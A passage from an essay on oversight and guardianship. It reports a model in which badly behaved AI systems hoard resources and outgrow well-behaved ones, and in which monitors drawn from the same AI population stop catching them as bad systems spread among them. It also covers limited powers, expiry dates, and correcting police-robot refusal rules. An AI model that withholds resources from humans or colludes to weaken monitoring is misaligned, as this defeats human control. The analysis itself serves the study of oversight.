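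The regress might stop if the guardians watched one another, but another of Mohseni's results shows how this can fail. Suppose that well-behaved AI systems leave 10% of their resources to humans, while badly behaved ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors catch some of the bad systems and confiscate half their resources. If the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer as bad systems spread among them. If the monitors would catch 80% of bad systems when all the monitors are sound, bad systems die out as long as they make up less than 75% of the population. If they would catch only 25%, that threshold falls to 20%. Mutual supervision can therefore work or collapse, and Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population, which in H's case is an argument for foreign inspectors.

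Despite the regress, some guardians are less dangerous than G was. Five judges who can suspend a newspaper for a month, on published grounds and only by a unanimous vote, have much less power than a ruler who can close it at will.

An expiry date would limit the harm from mistakes without giving anyone the power to lift the immunity early. If H's immunity lasted ten years, a bad grant would do harm for ten years at most. But after that, H would have to negotiate a new one, perhaps with a G that had far better machines and no further need of human help. A long term therefore suits a newspaper, which can usually do only limited harm. But an error in the rules that decide what every police robot will refuse to do could affect everyone in the territory, so a way to correct those rules is probably worth the risk that somebody will misuse it.
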